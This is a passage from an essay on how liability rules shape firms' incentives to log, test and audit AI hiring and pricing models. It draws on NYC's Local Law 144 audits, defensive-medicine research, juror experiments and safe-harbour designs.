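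Strict liability weakens a firm's incentive not to know about harm that victims can see. A strictly liable hotel must compensate a guest burned by the shower whether or not it knew that the shower lacked a mixing valve, so a temperature log adds little to what it owes unless the court punishes it for ignoring a known danger. Under negligence, the same log may prove the hotel's fault. For hidden harm, such as a wrong ranking, the incentive largely remains under strict liability, because the applicant may have no way to learn that she has a claim except through the report.

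Courts can hold missing records against a firm. In American federal courts, however, a judge can tell jurors to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the firm only if it meant to deprive the other side of them. This rule covers records that the firm had and should have kept for a lawsuit, so it does not apply to a firm's failure to turn on logging.

English courts have gone further where the firm had a duty to create the record. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a ferry company had failed to measure the noise on its ships, and the Court of Appeal held that a defendant whose breach leaves the claimant short of evidence risks adverse findings. The AI Act's logging duty could eventually support the same argument against deployers of high-risk systems. The argument would be harder to apply to tests, since no law lists the tests a hotel group should run on a hiring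 model.

Courts can discourage firms from turning logging off by presuming an error whenever logs are missing, but the presumption must be strong to influence the firms with the worst models. Suppose applicants win 90 per cent of cases in which a log shows an error, 10 per cent in which the log is clean and 30 per cent in which there is no log. A firm that expects half of its logs to show an error would lose 50 per cent of cases with logs and 30 per cent without them, so it turns logging off. If the presumption raised applicants' success rate without logs to 70 per cent, the firm would turn logging back on. But a firm that expected 80 per cent of its logs to show an error would lose 74 per cent of cases with logs, so it would still keep logging off. A presumption strong enough to make that firm keep logs would also penalise firms that lost theirs in a server failure.

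### Doctors whose patients cannot sue

The best measurement of defensive behaviour comes from American military hospitals. Active-duty patients cannot sue over treatment there, but their dependants treated in the same hospitals can, as can anyone treated at a civilian hospital. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) notes that similar patients rarely have different rights to sue.

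In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Frakes and Gruber used these differences and base hospital closures that changed where patients received care. They found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients. In an interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, they said that much of the reduction seemed to come from fewer diagnostic tests, and that the effect on total American health spending was limited.

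Malpractice law is fault-based, so a doctor can use an extra scan as evidence of diligence. The finding fits the theory that a fault rule leads people to take precautions in order to show a court they were careful. But the 5 per cent effect is modest, and the extra tests may have helped a few patients without changing the average enough to detect. A scan also has a medical use, whereas a signed checklist at the hotel may have no practical use.

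### Symbolic and cosmetic compliance

Research on American employers is closer to the hotel group's situation. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how firms responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination but gave employers little detail on how to comply. Many created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Edelman called these symbolic structures because a firm could have them whether or not it treated people fairly.

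In 2011, Edelman and colleagues examined more than 1,000 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly accepted these structures as evidence of fairness without asking whether they worked. Most of these cases depended on whether the employer had meant to discriminate, so a policy against discrimination was obvious evidence to offer the court.

Firms can also respond with paperwork when liability is strict at first but the law allows a defense based on their procedures. An American employer is liable for harassment by a supervisor even if senior managers did nothing wrong. But since 1998, it has been able to avoid liability in some of these cases by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its procedures. A complaints procedure can therefore help protect the employer from liability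 even if few employees trust it.

In 2003, the law professor Kimberly Krawiec described a similar problem in corporate crime, which she called cosmetic compliance. American companies can be guilty even of crimes that their employees commit against company policy, but federal sentencing guidelines reduce the fine if the company has an effective compliance programme. Krawiec argued that courts and prosecutors struggle to tell effective programmes from cosmetic ones, and that there was little evidence that the programmes reduced misconduct.

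Some internal structures do change results. In a 2006 study of 708 American workplaces over three decades, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly found that women and Black employees made larger gains in management after employers made a particular person or committee responsible for diversity than after they introduced diversity training. For the hotel group, this suggests making one manager responsible for the hiring model's error rate, with the power to stop using the model, before paying for a course on responsible AI.

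### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 provides the most direct evidence on AI. Since July 2023, employers that rely heavily on automated hiring tools have had to commission an independent audit each year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The audit calculates an impact ratio for each group, which is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. American regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

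The city can fine an employer for skipping the audit, but publishing a terrible result still complies with the law. The law is therefore neither a fault rule nor strict liability for harm.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Missing documents did not prove non-compliance, because each employer decides whether its tool falls under the law and outsiders cannot check that decision. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

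Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, fell below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Wright and colleagues suggest that these clients held back because the city's fines would be at most about $547,500 a year, while a published audit could help applicants bring a much larger discrimination case.

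Federal discrimination law can hold an employer responsible for a tool's effects without proof of intent. President Trump told federal agencies in 2025 to give such cases low priority, but applicants can still sue. If fear of these lawsuits kept the worst audits off employers' websites, then liability for outcomes led firms to hide what they had learned. Wright and colleagues could not prove this, because employers may have had other reasons for publishing nothing.

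Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined 116 audits, all they could find by November 2024. Of these, 53 per cent had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure because each audit contains many ratios, and most can be high even when one is below 0.8.

Many of the audits showed little about the tools. In 83 per cent, auditors did not know the race or sex of some applicants. If all of those applicants had belonged to the group in question, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8, compared with 28 per cent if they had resembled the other applicants. Some auditors used invented data instead of real applicants, and in at least one case they generated the scores at random, which cannot show how a tool treats people. An employer could also rely on pooled data from other firms that used the same tool, even if the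 data included few or none of its own applicants.

New York City missed most of the problems in the employer audits it reviewed. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the state comptroller's December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 employers' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 in the same set. Three-quarters of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible agency. The agency has since promised to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools, which would make it riskier for employers to rely on a purely formal audit.

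Employers could also avoid the law by changing how they used a tool or described its role. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, an employer is not covered if human managers play the predominant part in its decisions. That gives the hotel group a reason to require a manager's signature on every rejection, whether or not the manager reads the application. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that other employers avoided the tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing the law.

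### What jurors reward

Courts that judge how a decision was made may reward the wrong procedures. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to imagine a lawsuit over a cancer patient's treatment. An AI system had recommended either the standard drug dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

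In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new American participants and added German adults and doctors. German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries.

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
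|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Doctors who overruled the AI to give an unusual dose received the lowest ratings in all four groups. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, doctors gained little or no protection by giving the standard dose instead. A doctor who worries mainly about lawsuits therefore has a reason to accept conventional advice and little legal reason to reject unconventional advice.

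The effect may be weakening. Among Americans, the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice was 1.90 points in 2020 and 0.71 in 2023, although the two samples came from different survey companies. Participants also judged a short written story without hearing experts argue about it. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is confident the advice will hurt the patient can still lower the risk of a lawsuit by rejecting it, because an unharmed patient has nothing to sue over.

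Experiments on how people judge radiologists have produced similar results. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one where members of the public judged a radiologist who missed an abnormality in a patient who later died. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, participants were more likely to blame the radiologist if an AI had found the abnormality, but judged the radiologist less harshly if they knew how often the AI was wrong. Penn State adds that they were less likely to blame a radiologist who had agreed with the AI.

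In a follow-up with 282 participants, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* tested whether the radiologist's workflow also mattered. Nearly 75 per cent thought that a radiologist who read the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53 per cent for one who read it twice and made the same mistake. The protection comes from having done the second reading, however quick it was. Jurors could still be rewarding real oversight, since a second reading may well catch errors in practice.

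All of these experiments concern negligence. Under strict liability, jurors would not have to decide whether the radiologist was reasonable.

### What firms have done since 2025

There is little direct evidence of how firms that use AI have responded to liability. No published study appears to compare how much they test their models under strict liability and under negligence. Company filings show that firms are aware of AI risks. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72 per cent of S&P 500 companies disclosed a material AI risk in 2025, up from 12 per cent in 2023. But a warning in an annual report gives a company some protection against lawsuits from its investors, and it doesn't show whether anyone checks the models.

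The law firm DLA Piper advises New York employers to have outside counsel review their existing audits under legal privilege, which can keep the findings out of court. It also advises them to keep organised records of compliance. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, warns that the city's agency now has more staff and a new data-analysis division. It advises firms to list their AI tools and plan which records to preserve before the agency contacts them.

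The US Justice Department gives similar advice on pricing. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that Daniel Glad, a senior official, told companies in September to review pricing tools for competition problems at deployment and to document the review as they do it. Some of this would improve oversight, since a firm can't test a tool it no longer knows it uses. But this is only advice, and firms may do more or less than their lawyers recommend.

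### Rewarding results instead of files

A safe harbour protects a firm from liability if the firm meets a stated condition. If that condition is having a certificate or a policy, the law again rewards paperwork. Legislators could instead require a measured result, such as a maximum share of wrong rankings after review. In the hiring example, targeted review leaves 55 errors in 10,000 applications and full review leaves 40.

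| Error rate needed for protection | What the group chooses | Group's cost | Total cost, including harm to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour | Targeted review | €315,000 | €315,000 |
| 0.6% | Targeted review | €40,000 | €315,000 |
| 0.5% | Full review | €200,000 | €400,000 |
| 0.3% | Targeted review | €315,000 | €315,000 |

At 0.6 per cent, the safe harbour preserves the best level of review but leaves applicants with €275,000 of uncompensated harm. At 0.5 per cent, the group buys a full review that costs more than it is worth, because doing so frees the group from all liability. At 0.3 per cent, neither kind of review qualifies, so the safe harbour has no effect.

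The error rate is also hard to measure precisely. An auditor who rechecked 2,000 applications after targeted review would expect to find 11 errors, but could easily find 8 or 14 by chance, which would put the measured rate at 0.4 or 0.7 per cent. Chance would matter less if damages fell gradually with the error rate. But any protection from liability also weakens the group's reason to keep the riskiest applications away from the model.

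Protecting internal tests deals more directly with firms' incentive not to know about their models' faults. Since 1996, American credit law has prevented applicants from using the results of certain tests that lenders run on themselves, such as sending invented customers to a branch, provided that the lender corrects any likely violation it finds. The protection doesn't cover an analysis of existing loan files. A similar rule would let the hotel group run invented applications through its model without creating evidence against itself, while rejected applicants could still demand the records of their own rankings. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives firms a defence against state penalties if they discover a violation through their own testing. Without a duty to correct violations, such a defence could protect a firm that finds one and leaves it uncorrected.

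Competition authorities can make ignorance risky for firms by rewarding whoever reports first. According to Morrison Foerster, Glad urged companies to seek leniency at the first sign of wrongdoing, before they finish an internal investigation. The department also pays whistle-blowers, and engineers, vendors and managers may each know part of how a pricing tool works. A hotel group that chooses not to examine its pricing data may therefore hear about a problem from investigators. But leniency gives the group no reason to check whether its model keeps prices high by lawful means.

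Incident reporting can spread knowledge that firms would otherwise hide for fear of lawsuits. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots, and the aviation regulator ordinarily waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. Hotels could report boiler faults in the same way, and a neutral body could warn every hotel that uses the same version of the model. But confidential reports don't help victims sue, and firms would probably submit fewer reports if they were public.

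Audits of outcomes could make it harder for firms to fake good compliance records, if auditors examine results for each position and not only the overall totals. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used hiring models from one supplier, pymetrics. Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But the models had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6 per cent of the positions with enough data to test, even though the supplier tried to remove bias from every model.

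Pooling results across jobs can hide a disparity in one of them. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for each of two jobs, and the model selects half of the men for each. If it selects 30 per cent of the women for the first job and 60 per cent for the second, it selects 45 per cent of women overall. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is then 0.90 overall, but 0.60 for the first job. An auditor should therefore report each job separately where there are enough applicants. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend that employers submit audits to a public archive, keep the old ones and identify the version of the tool, so that nobody can quietly replace a bad result.

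How auditors are chosen and paid also affects whether they report honestly. In an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues compared auditors whom the plants chose and paid with auditors who were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and spot-checked. The randomly assigned auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less. A city could likewise assign auditors to employers and recheck some of their work, so that the auditor of the hotel group's hiring model would gain little from a flattering report.
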